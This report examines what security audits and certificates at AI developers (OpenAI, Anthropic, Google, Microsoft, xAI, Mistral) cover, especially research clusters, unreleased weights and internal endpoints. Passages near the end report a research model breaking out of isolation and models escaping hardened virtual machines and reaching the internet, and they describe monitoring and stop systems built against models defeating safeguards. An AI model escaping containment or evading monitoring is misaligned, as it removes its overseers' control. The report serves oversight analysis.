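Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) requires larger providers of its employment services to obtain an ISO 27001 certificate, and it adds its own conditions. Providers can leave out a business area only if the area passes the tests described earlier, such as having no potential to access sensitive data. DEWR also expects providers to consider controls from the Australian government's Information Security Manual (ISM), in addition to those in Annex A. Providers still set their scope through ISO's flexible procedure, but DEWR can refuse to sign a contract with a provider that doesn't meet its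 conditions.

FedRAMP's rule would change Tansy's audit considerably if a US agency started using the API. The table is for a case in which Tansy copies some customers' requests to the cluster, where researchers use them to find the model's mistakes.

| System at Tansy | In the ISMS now | Under FedRAMP's rule |
|---|---|---|
| API servers | Yes | In scope, because they handle the agency's requests |
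| Company-wide login service, run by central IT | No | In scope, because whoever controls it could log in to the API servers |
| Storage on the cluster for copied requests | No | In scope if it holds any of the agency's requests |
| Cluster machines from which researchers log in to the API servers | No | Probably in scope, because an intruder there could reach the agency's data |
| System that delivers finished models to the API | No | Probably in scope, because someone could tamper with a model and corrupt the agency's results |
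| Separate machines that hold only unreleased models | No | Out of scope if they can't reach or affect the agency's data |
| Payroll | No | Out of scope on the same condition |

The rule would bring into scope several systems that Tansy had left out, including part of the cluster. But Tansy could take most of the cluster back out of scope by deleting the copied requests, closing the researchers' route to the API servers and checking each finished model on a separate machine before release. These steps would serve the rule's purpose by making the agency's data safer, but they would do nothing to stop an employee from misusing an unreleased model.

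That limit comes from what each rule protects. PCI DSS covers systems that handle card numbers, CMMC covers those that handle government information, and FedRAMP covers those that handle agencies' data. If a rule covered systems that handle the weights of powerful models (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to run a copy), the assessor would start with the cluster. The scope would then extend to the login service, the administrators' laptops and any internal endpoint connected to the machines that held the weights. The API would be in scope too, but only as one of several places where Tansy keeps and runs its models.

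### What AI laws require companies to cover

Recent AI laws cover the model itself. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026.

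The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs the chapter on safety and security must decide which attackers it intends to stop, and these must include insiders. It must protect a model's weights until it publishes or securely deletes them, so the code covers an unreleased model on a research cluster. The code exempts only models that are less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

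An appendix lists specific measures, several of which address the gaps in Tansy's cluster. It calls for companies to keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, control and monitor access to those devices, and regularly review who has permission. They should also harden the software interfaces people use to reach the weights and run background checks on staff who could get access. A signatory may substitute other measures that achieve the same ends. The appendix also calls for checks on whether the protection works, including independent outside reviews where needed. It doesn't require a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate, and a certificate covering only a customer API would be poor evidence that the company had taken these measures.

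California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company, and how it handles risks from using its models internally.

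California's SB 53 explicitly covers areas that a company can leave out of a SOC 2 report, but it relies on disclosure. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using outside assessors and how it incorporates national and international standards. The law doesn't specify which systems an assessor must see, and a company could name ISO 27001 as a standard even if its own certificate didn't cover the place where it stores its model weights. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If a developer claimed to secure its unreleased weights and offered as proof a certificate that didn't cover them, the attorney general would have grounds to investigate.

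New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53, including the requirement to publish a framework. It adds an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, it has no equivalent of the PCI DSS rule on connected systems.

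The three laws are also more specific about the theft of a model than about its use. An employee can send requests to an unreleased model through an internal endpoint without having access to the weights, so controls on copying don't apply. The EU code's goal of preventing unauthorized access could cover the endpoint, and California's requirement on internal use could lead a company to restrict and log what employees do there. But neither requires a company to keep such logs or have an outside auditor read them.

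## What AI developers have published about their audit scope

None of these AI laws requires a developer to publish the scope of its SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate, so each company decides what to show outsiders. METR put its whole SOC 2 report on its website. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral give their SOC 2 reports only to customers or people who ask, and the public record for these companies is mostly product lists, help pages and short scope statements.

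### OpenAI

OpenAI has the most specific list of the four. Its *Product compliance status* (2026), a web page updated on July 28, 2026, has a table of eight enterprise products and three audit programs: SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001, and ISO 27701, which extends ISO 27001 to privacy. Six products have a tick for all three: ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT for Education, ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT for Teachers, the API Platform, and Codex, an assistant for coding and other work. ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a platform on which companies run voice and chat agents, have only two ticks each, so customers of either may want to check which one is missing.

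The table's key is ambiguous. A blank means "not in scope or not applicable". SOC 2 and ISO 27001 seem to apply to any product that OpenAI sells to businesses, so a blank for either one probably means that OpenAI hasn't submitted the product for audit. A tick means "publicly supported or in scope", and OpenAI doesn't explain how a product could be publicly supported without being in scope.

The table has no row for the versions of ChatGPT that individuals use, or for research clusters, internal model endpoints or experimental tools. For consumer ChatGPT, a missing row is weaker evidence of being out of scope than a blank would be, because the table's heading limits it to enterprise products. But a reader of OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the site where customers collect audit documents, could think that every product is covered. Its introduction states that "our products are covered in our SOC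 2 Type 2 report" and mentions no exceptions. OpenAI directs readers to the compliance page for the products in scope only further down, in the announcement of the latest report.

The published scopes of three OpenAI reports show how the audit boundary has changed. The first is a SOC 3 report, the short version for the public, which is still available as a reposted copy.

| Period | Type | Products | Categories |
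|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2022 | SOC 3 | The API | Security |
| January to June 2025 | SOC 2 Type 2 | API Platform, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, ChatGPT Team | Security, availability, confidentiality, privacy |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | SOC 2 Type 2 | Those with a SOC 2 tick on the compliance page | Security, availability, confidentiality, privacy |

The scope of OpenAI's SOC 2 reports has grown with the range of products it sells to organizations. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, in the middle of the first audit period, but that report covered only the API. The last two periods cover 18 months without a gap. Processing integrity is the only category OpenAI left out of both reports. This omission matters to a customer who wants assurance that the service processes data completely and accurately, but much less to someone asking which employees can use a model.

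OpenAI's compliance page lists the products now in scope but not when each was added. If OpenAI had added a product in the spring of 2026, the auditor might have tested its controls for only the last few weeks of the period. To find out, a customer would have to check the report itself, where DC 9 requires OpenAI to describe significant changes to the system.

Unlike the newer product lists, the 2022 report names the parts of the company whose people ran the audited system. These functional areas include Applied AI, IT, security, human resources and leadership, but no research group. OpenAI was then a much smaller company with one audited product, so this is evidence of the audit's scope in 2022, not today. A newer SOC 3 report could show the current scope. StackPosture's *OpenAI*, a page on a site that tracks vendors' certifications, recorded in June 2026 that anyone could download one from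 the trust portal.

OpenAI's ISO 27001 certificate is also public. OpenAI describes the certificate's scope as the management system for the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, and its general *Security & privacy* page names the same three services. The compliance page, however, has ISO 27001 ticks for at least six products. OpenAI may have widened the certificate without updating the older descriptions. It may also regard the products for healthcare and teachers as versions of ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, and Codex as something customers reach through them. For customers, the current certificate is a more reliable source than OpenAI's own web pages, because a certification body has to approve its wording.

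The trust portal lists an "ISO SoA", the statement of applicability, but not who may open it. Even if anyone can, it may help as little with questions about research as Tansy's did.

OpenAI also takes part in schemes where an outside rule sets the scope. It reports that it complies with PCI DSS, the payment card standard, for the ChatGPT components that support "delegated payment processing", in which ChatGPT helps a user pay a merchant. For government customers, OpenAI offers separate versions of ChatGPT and the API, which its compliance page lists under FedRAMP and a similar Texas program. Government users of the API send requests to a designated endpoint. Separate versions probably make it easier to keep the rest of OpenAI's systems outside the FedRAMP boundary, just as Tansy could shrink its own boundary by cutting the connections between its cluster and its API.

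### Anthropic

Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2 reports, an ISO 27001 certificate and an ISO 42001 certificate in a help article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API. The article links to a separate page for consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max), but Anthropic doesn't state that those plans are out of scope. Anyone who wants the documents has to request them through Anthropic's trust portal.

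A state government's filing is more precise. The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) approved two Anthropic services, Claude for Enterprise and the API, on April 9, 2026, with an expiry date of April 8, 2029. People can use Claude for Enterprise through a browser, a desktop application or the coding tool Claude Code. According to the filing, Anthropic hosts Claude for Enterprise within its "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment", and all processing for the API takes place there too.

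This wording describes an environment, which could be broader than the list of products on OpenAI's page. If Anthropic ran its consumer plans on the same servers, much of what protects business customers' data would also protect consumers' data. But the wording doesn't make clear which parts of the environment the auditor examined or what Anthropic counts as production. METR used the word "production" to exclude its developers' sandboxes. The filing mentions no research systems, which isn't surprising, since the Texas form limits the description to 200 words and a state agency mainly needs to know where its own prompts go.

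Anthropic (2026) describes how it protects the models themselves in a separate document, an account of its voluntary commitments that it updated on July 23, 2026. It writes that it protects its models with multifactor authentication, a check on each user's access, and "two-party controls." Two-party control normally means that one person can't get access without a second person's approval. Anthropic mentions these measures under the heading of security during external testing, and adds that it runs its internal evaluations on its own infrastructure.

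Someone worried about employees' access to powerful models would want an auditor to test those controls. An auditor may have done so. If two-party control protects the copies of Claude that serve customers, Anthropic's SOC 2 report could well include it. Anthropic also writes that independent assessors evaluate its cybersecurity measures and that the resulting documents are on its Trust Center. But it doesn't specify which measures they evaluated, and it doesn't connect two-party control to either SOC 2 or ISO 27001. A customer with the full SOC 2 report could check whether two-party control is listed, but the public has only Anthropic's description.

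The same account refers to the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025 to comply with California's SB 53 and other rules. The framework covers how the company protects model weights. Anthropic's public statements therefore treat certificates for products separately from safeguards for models, and the only link between the two is the general remark about independent assessors.

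Anthropic also requires vendors that store, process or host its data or infrastructure to undergo independent security audits and hold recognized certifications. Whether this protects Anthropic depends on the scope each vendor chose, so Anthropic has to ask vendors the same questions about scope that its customers might ask about Claude.

### Google and Microsoft

Google's public list is much longer than OpenAI's. The table in Google Cloud (2026), last modified on July 16, 2026, shows whether each service is covered by Google's ISO certificates, SOC reports, PCI DSS certification and penetration testing. The AI products covered by both ISO 27001 and SOC include the Gemini app, Gemini Enterprise, Gemini Code Assist and Generative AI on Vertex AI, which customers use to build on Google's models.

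The columns don't always match. Google Kubernetes Engine on AWS, for example, is within the ISO 27001 scope but has no tick for the SOC reports. A customer who knew only that Google had both kinds of document might assume they covered the same services.

Several rows list research tools that Google rents to customers, much as Microsoft rents out Azure DevTest Labs, which is on its certificate. Ray on Vertex spreads large computing jobs, such as model training, over many machines, and Vertex AI Workbench gives data scientists a place to write and run experiments. A tick covers Google's operation of the service for those customers. It doesn't show that Google's own researchers use the service to train Gemini, or that an auditor looked at their work. No row names Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, or any internal research system.

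The list includes the Gemini app among the Google Workspace services and takes its definitions from Google's agreement with the customer. The tick clearly matters to an organization that pays for Workspace, but it is less clear what it means for someone who uses Gemini with a free personal account.

Google keeps more than 40 earlier versions of its list of services in scope, going back to June 2017. They show roughly when a service came into scope and whether Google later removed it. OpenAI's compliance page is still at version 1.0, so it has no earlier versions to compare yet.

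An old certificate shows how Google has worded the boundary behind such a list. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2024), reissued in January 2024 and expired that May, was "limited to Enterprise Customers" and to the common infrastructure and supporting systems for "selected production infrastructure". It listed more than 100 data centers and more than 100 offices, including one in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. A research team there would have been in scope only if it worked on the selected production infrastructure or a system that supported it.

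The certificate restricted the ISMS to what Google had defined in an implementation manual dated July 31, 2023, and didn't specify which infrastructure Google had selected. A reader could look up roughly 250 places and still need the manual to find the boundary. The certificate also recorded that all 93 Annex A controls were "in scope". As in the statements of XiltriX and Revenera, this describes the controls that Google applied, not the systems it applied them to.

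Google Cloud also provides its SOC 3 reports only on request, telling customers to contact sales or support, but it publishes the list of services the reports cover.

The clearest reference to AI training in any of these scopes is the entry for Azure Singularity, a training scheduler, in Microsoft's 2024 certificate, which has expired. Schellman issued the certificate, and the easiest copy to find is on the sustainability pages of Osotspa, a Thai drinks company, rather than on Microsoft's site. A company that republishes a supplier's certificate has little reason to replace it when the scope changes, so readers should check the dates on such copies.

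Microsoft's certificate also covered the Azure service through which customers use OpenAI's models. An organization using an OpenAI model would therefore look at Microsoft's certificate if it sent requests through Azure, and at OpenAI's if it used OpenAI's API. Both scope statements describe the services that deliver the model, but neither identifies the computers on which OpenAI developed it.

### xAI and Mistral

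*Security* (2026), a page in xAI's API documentation, states that the company is "SOC 2 Type 2 compliant". A report therefore probably exists, but the statement doesn't show whether the auditor qualified the opinion. The page, updated on May 9, 2026, refers customers who have signed a nondisclosure agreement to xAI's trust center for more information.

The company's main security page, *Trust & Security*, uses the newer name SpaceXSI. The company promises regular backups and documented patching for "in-scope systems", but the page doesn't define that term or mention SOC 2 or ISO 27001. Outside specialists test "the production application" for weaknesses at least once a year. The company also encrypts its laptops' disks, runs software on the laptops to detect attacks, and trains employees in security every year. These shared controls should cover researchers as well as product staff. Security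 logs are kept for 180 days and data access logs for 365. The page doesn't specify whether those logs include requests to internal model endpoints, which would matter a great deal for employees' use of unreleased models.

xAI's broadest public description of a product appears in the document with the least outside checking. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Grok* (2026) describes grok.com with its free and paid plans, and mentions the API. The alliance is an industry body that keeps a public register of cloud services' security documents. Grok's entry, dated January 19, 2026, is a self-assessment, for which a company fills in a standard questionnaire with yes, no or not applicable and can add explanations. OpenAI has an entry at the same level for its business products and API. An entry of this kind can be useful to a customer who wants quick answers, but no auditor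 has tested them.

Mistral, the French developer, gives the fewest details. It says on its help page that it complies with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 27701, and that readers can request the reports through its trust center. The page doesn't list the products the reports cover, so a reader has to obtain the documents to find out how broad the scope is.

### Certificates for AI management

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon also have certificates or certified systems under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI. Like ISO 27001, it applies to a management system whose scope the company defines. But while ISO 27001 covers information security, ISO 42001 covers how a company governs the AI systems it develops, sells or uses, including who is responsible for them, how it assesses their risks and what it tells the people they affect. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* notes that the standard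 doesn't mandate specific AI controls.

Suppose Tansy obtained an ISO 42001 certificate for its language models. The auditor might ask how Tansy decides that a new model is ready for release, who signs off on the decision and how Tansy dealt with problems found in testing. Researchers take part in all of this, so the audit could come closer to their work than a SOC 2 examination of the API. But Tansy could have a thorough release process and still let any researcher copy any model. The auditor might notice this, since security is part of responsible AI management, but the certificate wouldn't be good evidence that anyone had tested the access rules on the cluster.

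Google Cloud's head of risk and compliance announced Google's certificate on December 18, 2024 (Manfra, 2024). Its scope is again a set of products, which Google Cloud now lists as Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. Anyone can look up the certificate in IAF CertSearch.

Anthropic (2025) followed on January 13, 2025, with a certificate from Schellman. Anthropic said the management system includes policies for the design, development and deployment of AI systems, testing and monitoring, transparency toward users, and clear responsibilities. The mention of design and development suggests that the system covers more than the finished products, but the announcement doesn't quote the scope statement. Neither does the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), which has recorded the certificate since October 21, 2025. Anthropic put the certificate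 on its Trust Center.

The missing scope statement matters because Anthropic, in its account of its voluntary commitments, lists external certification among the ways it assesses and reduces catastrophic and other risks. It writes that such certifications provide "independent validation of our risk frameworks". The certificate is evidence that an accredited body examined Anthropic's management of AI and found it met the standard. Whether the body also examined the company's policy on catastrophic risks depends on the scope and on what the auditors sampled. Even if it did, it would have checked that Anthropic had a process and followed it, not that a particular safeguard would stop an employee from stealing a model.

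OpenAI's ISO 42001 scope is the broadest as written. OpenAI says the system covers its "consumer and business AI products and models", in its role as both a producer and a provider of AI. ISO uses "AI producer" to mean an organization that designs and develops AI systems. This is the only published OpenAI scope that mentions models separately from products, and it includes the consumer products that the compliance page leaves out. It is unclear whether the scope covers unreleased models, because "consumer and business" may describe the models as well as the products.

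The published scope of OpenAI's ISO information security certificate is the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI also has an ISO certificate that covers models, so someone who saw both badges could easily mistake them for certification of the models' security.

Amazon's certificate for its cloud division, AWS, also covers a specified list of services. AWS warns its customers that they are "not automatically certified by association", and this applies to AI developers that rent its computers. A developer's research cluster could run in a data center whose owner has every certificate in this section, and none of those certificates would cover the developer's own rules for the cluster.

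### The public record by company

The table combines the SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 scopes. "Research named" means that a published scope mentions research, model development or the systems used for it.

| Company | Products named | Research named | Not openly published |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Eight enterprise products, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex; consumer products only under ISO 42001 | No research systems, but "models" under ISO 42001 | The SOC 2 report, which is available to customers |
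| Anthropic | Claude for Enterprise and the API in the Texas filing; commercial products in general on its help page | No | The SOC 2 report, which is available on request |
| Google | A long list of cloud and Workspace services, including the Gemini app and Gemini Enterprise | No, apart from tools that customers rent | The manual that defined the ISMS in 2024; SOC 3 reports, which are available through sales or support |
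| Microsoft | Azure, Dynamics 365 and other online services, including Azure OpenAI Service, until June 2026 | Azure Singularity, and the development of the listed services | Which laboratories and test networks took part in that development |
| xAI | None for SOC 2; Grok in a self-assessment | No | The meaning of "in-scope systems"; details of its certifications, which require a nondisclosure agreement |
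| Mistral | None | No | The SOC 2 and ISO documents, which are available on request |

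## Whether research clusters and internal model endpoints are likely to be covered

Of the published scopes, only the one on Microsoft's expired certificate identifies the computers on which a developer trains its own models. Outsiders have to infer the likely coverage from the two schemes' rules and from what developers have written about their research security. An audit of products probably leaves out most of a research cluster. Internal model endpoints are harder to judge, because companies can build them in several ways.

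### What a research cluster holds

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give outside assessors some of the resources its own researchers use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the list, which includes model checkpoints (copies of a model's weights saved during training), source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems.

Someone who stole the final weights of Tansy's next model could run it. The training code and experiment records alone would not give a thief a model to run, but they would show which methods worked, which could save a competitor months of failed attempts. An employee could also misuse the cluster without stealing anything, because it has enough processors to run models on a very large scale. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, explains how the company handles models from training to release.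 According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI set 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI uses this example to show that a research setup can be larger than anything it offers the public.

### What customers have been promised

Suppose Tansy has promised customers that it will keep their requests confidential, delete them after 30 days and keep the API running. A researcher could copy the unreleased weights, training code and experiment records to a private disk without Tansy breaking any of these service commitments. As with Fennel's unreleased model, a SOC 2 auditor would have nothing to judge the access rules against.

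OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, distinguishes the company's research settings from those in which customers use its released models, partly because models in development may not have finished their safety training. That is a reason to guard research settings more closely, but it also makes it natural for a company to leave research out when it describes the system behind a product. The product lists that developers publish are consistent with leaving research out.

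Developers make promises about unreleased models mainly to governments and the public. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's law and the EU's code of practice. It lists encryption, continuous monitoring, multifactor authentication, approval by more than one person and detailed logging as protections for unreleased weights. A SOC 2 auditor wouldn't normally test these promises, because OpenAI didn't make them to the users of a service.

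A customer could change that by contract. A bank might worry that criminals would steal Tansy's next model and use it to attack banks, so it might insist on a clause about how Tansy protects unreleased weights. Tansy would then need the cluster's controls to keep its promise to the bank, and would find it harder to justify leaving them out of its system description. Most customers have little reason to ask for such a clause, since they worry more about their own data.

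ISO 27001 doesn't depend on promises to customers, so Tansy could choose to certify its cluster as well.

### How parts of a cluster can come into scope

An audit of products can still produce some evidence about a cluster, most often through shared controls. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, requires employees to log in with multifactor authentication on company-managed devices. A rule like that applies to researchers as well as product engineers. If Tansy's auditor checks that the company closes the single sign-on accounts of people who leave, the result is also evidence about whether former researchers can still reach the cluster, as long as single sign-on was their only way in. But a key that a researcher created on the cluster itself might keep working for months, and the auditor wouldn't see it.

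This kind of evidence becomes weaker as a developer isolates its cluster. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) reported that the company was removing potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment. Having fewer shared services makes it harder for an intruder to move between product and research systems, but it also gives an auditor of the product fewer places to learn about research. A developer's SOC 2 report may therefore contain almost no evidence about a well-isolated cluster.

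Weights also move from research to production, and an auditor may examine that handover, as in Fennel's case. At OpenAI, a model must pass a safety review before it goes to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞. An auditor could accept the record of such a review as evidence that the company controls changes to its product. But the audit trail would probably start with the version the company chose to release and leave out dozens of earlier checkpoints and perhaps a more capable model that it decided not to sell.

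Customer data can bring more of the cluster into scope than the weights do. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's statement that it trained two Claude 4 models partly on data from users who had opted in. If Tansy did the same with data from its API, its promises about confidentiality and deletion would still apply to that data in the cluster. The auditor would have good reason to examine where the data was stored, who could open it and how it was deleted. The auditor would have less reason to examine the finished model, although models sometimes memorize passages from their training data.

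How much this matters at Anthropic is unknown. Stanford CRFM found it unclear whether the data came only from the consumer chatbot or from other products too. If the data came only from consumer plans, it might not affect a SOC 2 report about commercial products.

The last route is an ISMS that covers the whole company, including research, as IBM's appears to do. The best published sign of one at an AI developer is in OpenAI's framework for regulators, which describes a security program that protects "critical assets, including model weights, training data, and customer data". OpenAI says the program is "aligned with" ISO 27001 and three related standards, and supported by SOC 2 Type 2 examinations.

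This passage doesn't establish that auditors have examined the protection of unreleased weights, though they may have. A company can align a program with a standard without having all of it certified. The model weights mentioned could also be those of released models, which sit on the servers behind products that are in scope. The audit could therefore have included the research cluster or stopped at the API. The narrower scope seems more likely, since the certificate scope that OpenAI publishes consists of products.

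### Three ways for employees to reach a model

Employees at AI developers use new models before customers do. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a new model after incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats staff use as a separate stage between research and release. Staff might use the model through a version of ChatGPT for employees, 日本時事新聞 reports, and at this stage the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls the move to this stage a major change in risk.

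Internal endpoints exist and can be powerful, but developers haven't made public how auditors treat them. The treatment probably depends on which of three arrangements a company uses, and a large developer may well use all three at once.

**Staff use the audited product.** Tansy could give its employees accounts on the customer API and let some of those accounts select the unreleased model. The model would then run on servers that the auditor examines. The auditor would probably see the quarterly review of the engineers who administer the servers, the approval to install the model, and the logs of administrators' logins and changes.

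But the auditor might never look at the list of employees who can select the unreleased model. Companies often assume in their SOC 2 reports that each customer manages its own users, and here the customer is Tansy itself. Tansy may also log every request for billing or to investigate abuse, and the auditor might check that nobody can tamper with the logs. But no promise to a customer requires Tansy to read what its own employees have asked the model to do, so the auditor might not check whether anyone does.

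OpenAI configures the classifiers that block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons the same way for employees as for the public, according to 日本時事新聞. That doesn't establish that its internal and public services run on the same servers, or that one audit covers both.

**Staff use a separate gateway.** A gateway, such as METR's Middleman, passes employees' requests to whichever model they choose. This can be the easiest arrangement to control because the company sets permissions and records requests in one place. METR put its gateway in scope, so its auditor could consider both the permissions and the request records.

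If Tansy left its gateway out of scope, the auditor would probably see only what the gateway shares with audited systems. For example, if employees sign in to it through single sign-on, the company's access review might cover who can open the gateway, but probably not which models each person can choose. The auditor would have no reason to open the request log. Many requests might also come from programs, including AI agents, which log in with service accounts. A review that listed only employees would miss those accounts.

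Anyone who can read the model's weights and start a job on the research cluster can run the model without an endpoint. A researcher at Tansy could load a checkpoint onto a few processors and send it requests from a script. The scheduling software would record who started the job and how long it ran, but the requests and answers would be kept only if the script saved them. The auditor of the API would probably see only the researcher's login to a shared system.

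OpenAI's August account confirms that models run on its research clusters in this broad sense. After a research model broke out of its isolation in July, the company paused model use in the clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with a possible route to the internet. OpenAI also acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and had not covered all the training and other runs that used tools.

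By November the company was monitoring all use of its frontier models in research, 日本時事新聞 reports, and had built a system called Control Room that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Control Room acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function into a program. If Control Room fails, output from research on frontier models also stops.

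With a layer like that, direct use of a model starts to resemble use through a gateway, and an auditor would have something definite to test. Still, OpenAI designed the monitoring mainly to catch models that misbehave. OpenAI says it looks for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. It might well detect an employee telling a model to steal files, but it would be less likely to detect one using an unreleased model to plan private stock trades, since that could look like ordinary analysis. In the August account, OpenAI doesn't mention any review of which employees may start a run.

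| How employees reach the model | Access reviews that the auditor would probably see | Logs that the auditor would probably see |
|---|---|---|
| Audited customer product | Reviews of the engineers who run it, but perhaps not of the staff who can select unreleased models | Administrators' logins and changes, and perhaps proof that request logs exist |
| Separate gateway outside the scope | Reviews of single sign-on accounts, perhaps including the gateway's user group | Logins through single sign-on, but no requests to models |
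| Directly on the cluster | At most, reviews of single sign-on accounts | At most, logins through shared systems |

The table is an inference from how SOC 2 examinations work. A company could have better coverage than any row indicates if it put the gateway or the cluster in scope, or showed the auditor controls on its employees' use of unreleased models.

### What developers have written about research security

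OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), the earliest of its published accounts of its research systems, describes at a high level how the company secured the supercomputers on which it trained models. Around that time, the company was also promoting six measures to protect model weights. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*, these included audit and compliance programs specific to AI. OpenAI would have had less reason to want such programs if it had thought ordinary audits covered weights adequately. This evidence is indirect, however, and the company has since rebuilt much of its research environment.

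Some employees thought OpenAI's security in those years was poor. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five anonymous people familiar with the matter, who recalled staff raising concerns with senior leaders and the board even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get hold of sensitive information about the company's technology. Two people also told Reuters that OpenAI had begun to change its approach. OpenAI already had a SOC 3 report on its API for the last three months of 2022. The report and the complaints could both have been accurate, because the employees were worried about the company's technology and the auditor had examined only one product.

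By April 2025, OpenAI's policy on severe risks set stricter rules for models with "High" capability. The company must limit access according to a person's job and need to know, log that access and review it regularly, and have more than one person approve changes to critical infrastructure. The policy says the company's security practices align with frameworks including ISO 27001 and SOC 2, and that standards specific to AI security are still "nascent".

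The changes OpenAI announced in August 2026 give some idea of how far its research environment had been from this ideal. OpenAI was reducing standing privileges, which are powerful access rights that people or programs hold permanently, and improving its ability to collect and monitor security logs. Annex A has controls on both subjects. OpenAI's latest SOC 2 audit period had ended only weeks earlier, on June 30, but that doesn't mean the auditor missed anything. If the cluster was outside the boundary, the auditor didn't examine its access rights and logs. Even if the auditor had examined them, it would have tested the controls OpenAI chose rather than tried to break in.

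OpenAI had its own strongest models try to break out of the rebuilt environment. It reported in October that they found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. This is a much tougher test than a SOC 2 auditor would normally perform, but OpenAI was testing itself, and it tested containment of the models rather than employees' access to them.

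The November document adds three layers of isolation around research, from restricted permissions to a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI says it is strict at this stage because the models haven't finished their safety training, the setups can be very large, and many actions happen without a person looking at each one. Oversight comes from within the organization. 日本時事新聞 reports that a safety group can check decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board supervises them.

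Anthropic's commitments are shorter. In the August 2025 edition of its account of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic mentioned two-party control, access checks, and safeguards "specifically tailored for AI model development". These controls would be valuable on a research cluster, but Anthropic doesn't specify where it applies them.

According to the same edition, outside evaluators, unlike Anthropic's own staff, used the API, with settings that prevented it from storing content. Since the API runs in the environment that the Texas filing describes as SOC 2-assessed, an outside tester's requests to Claude may be more likely to fall within an audit than an Anthropic researcher's.

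### Which outside reviews developers have promised

OpenAI's policy on severe risks states that "internal and external assessments" of security controls take place regularly and that the reports go to the company's leadership, but OpenAI doesn't promise to publish them. Its framework for regulators states that independent assessments validate the effectiveness of its security, but doesn't give their scope in that passage. A reader can't tell whether these assessments are the SOC 2 examinations, penetration tests of the cluster or something else.

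*Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a program, begun on November 16, 2026, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The program covers models during training and internal use, the two stages that product audits are least likely to include.

Apollo's part is the closest to a conventional audit. According to Mowshowitz, six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months and assess four claims. One is that models have not tried to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. To test that claim, Apollo will need records of internal use, and it may find out how complete they are. It could then publish evidence about logging at internal endpoints, which no SOC 2 report would contain. But Apollo is assessing what models do, and it could finish without asking whether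 the right employees have access.

METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model learns from trial and feedback). METR may set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI chose the run, much as a company chooses which product a SOC 2 auditor examines. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

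Apollo plans to publish some of its results in two public reports, under terms more open than those of a SOC 2 report. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

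The program is narrower than what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September, which was to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the program doesn't meet the pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar criticism from safety researchers. An evaluator with an employee's access could run a useful test by logging in as an ordinary member of staff and checking which unreleased models they could use.

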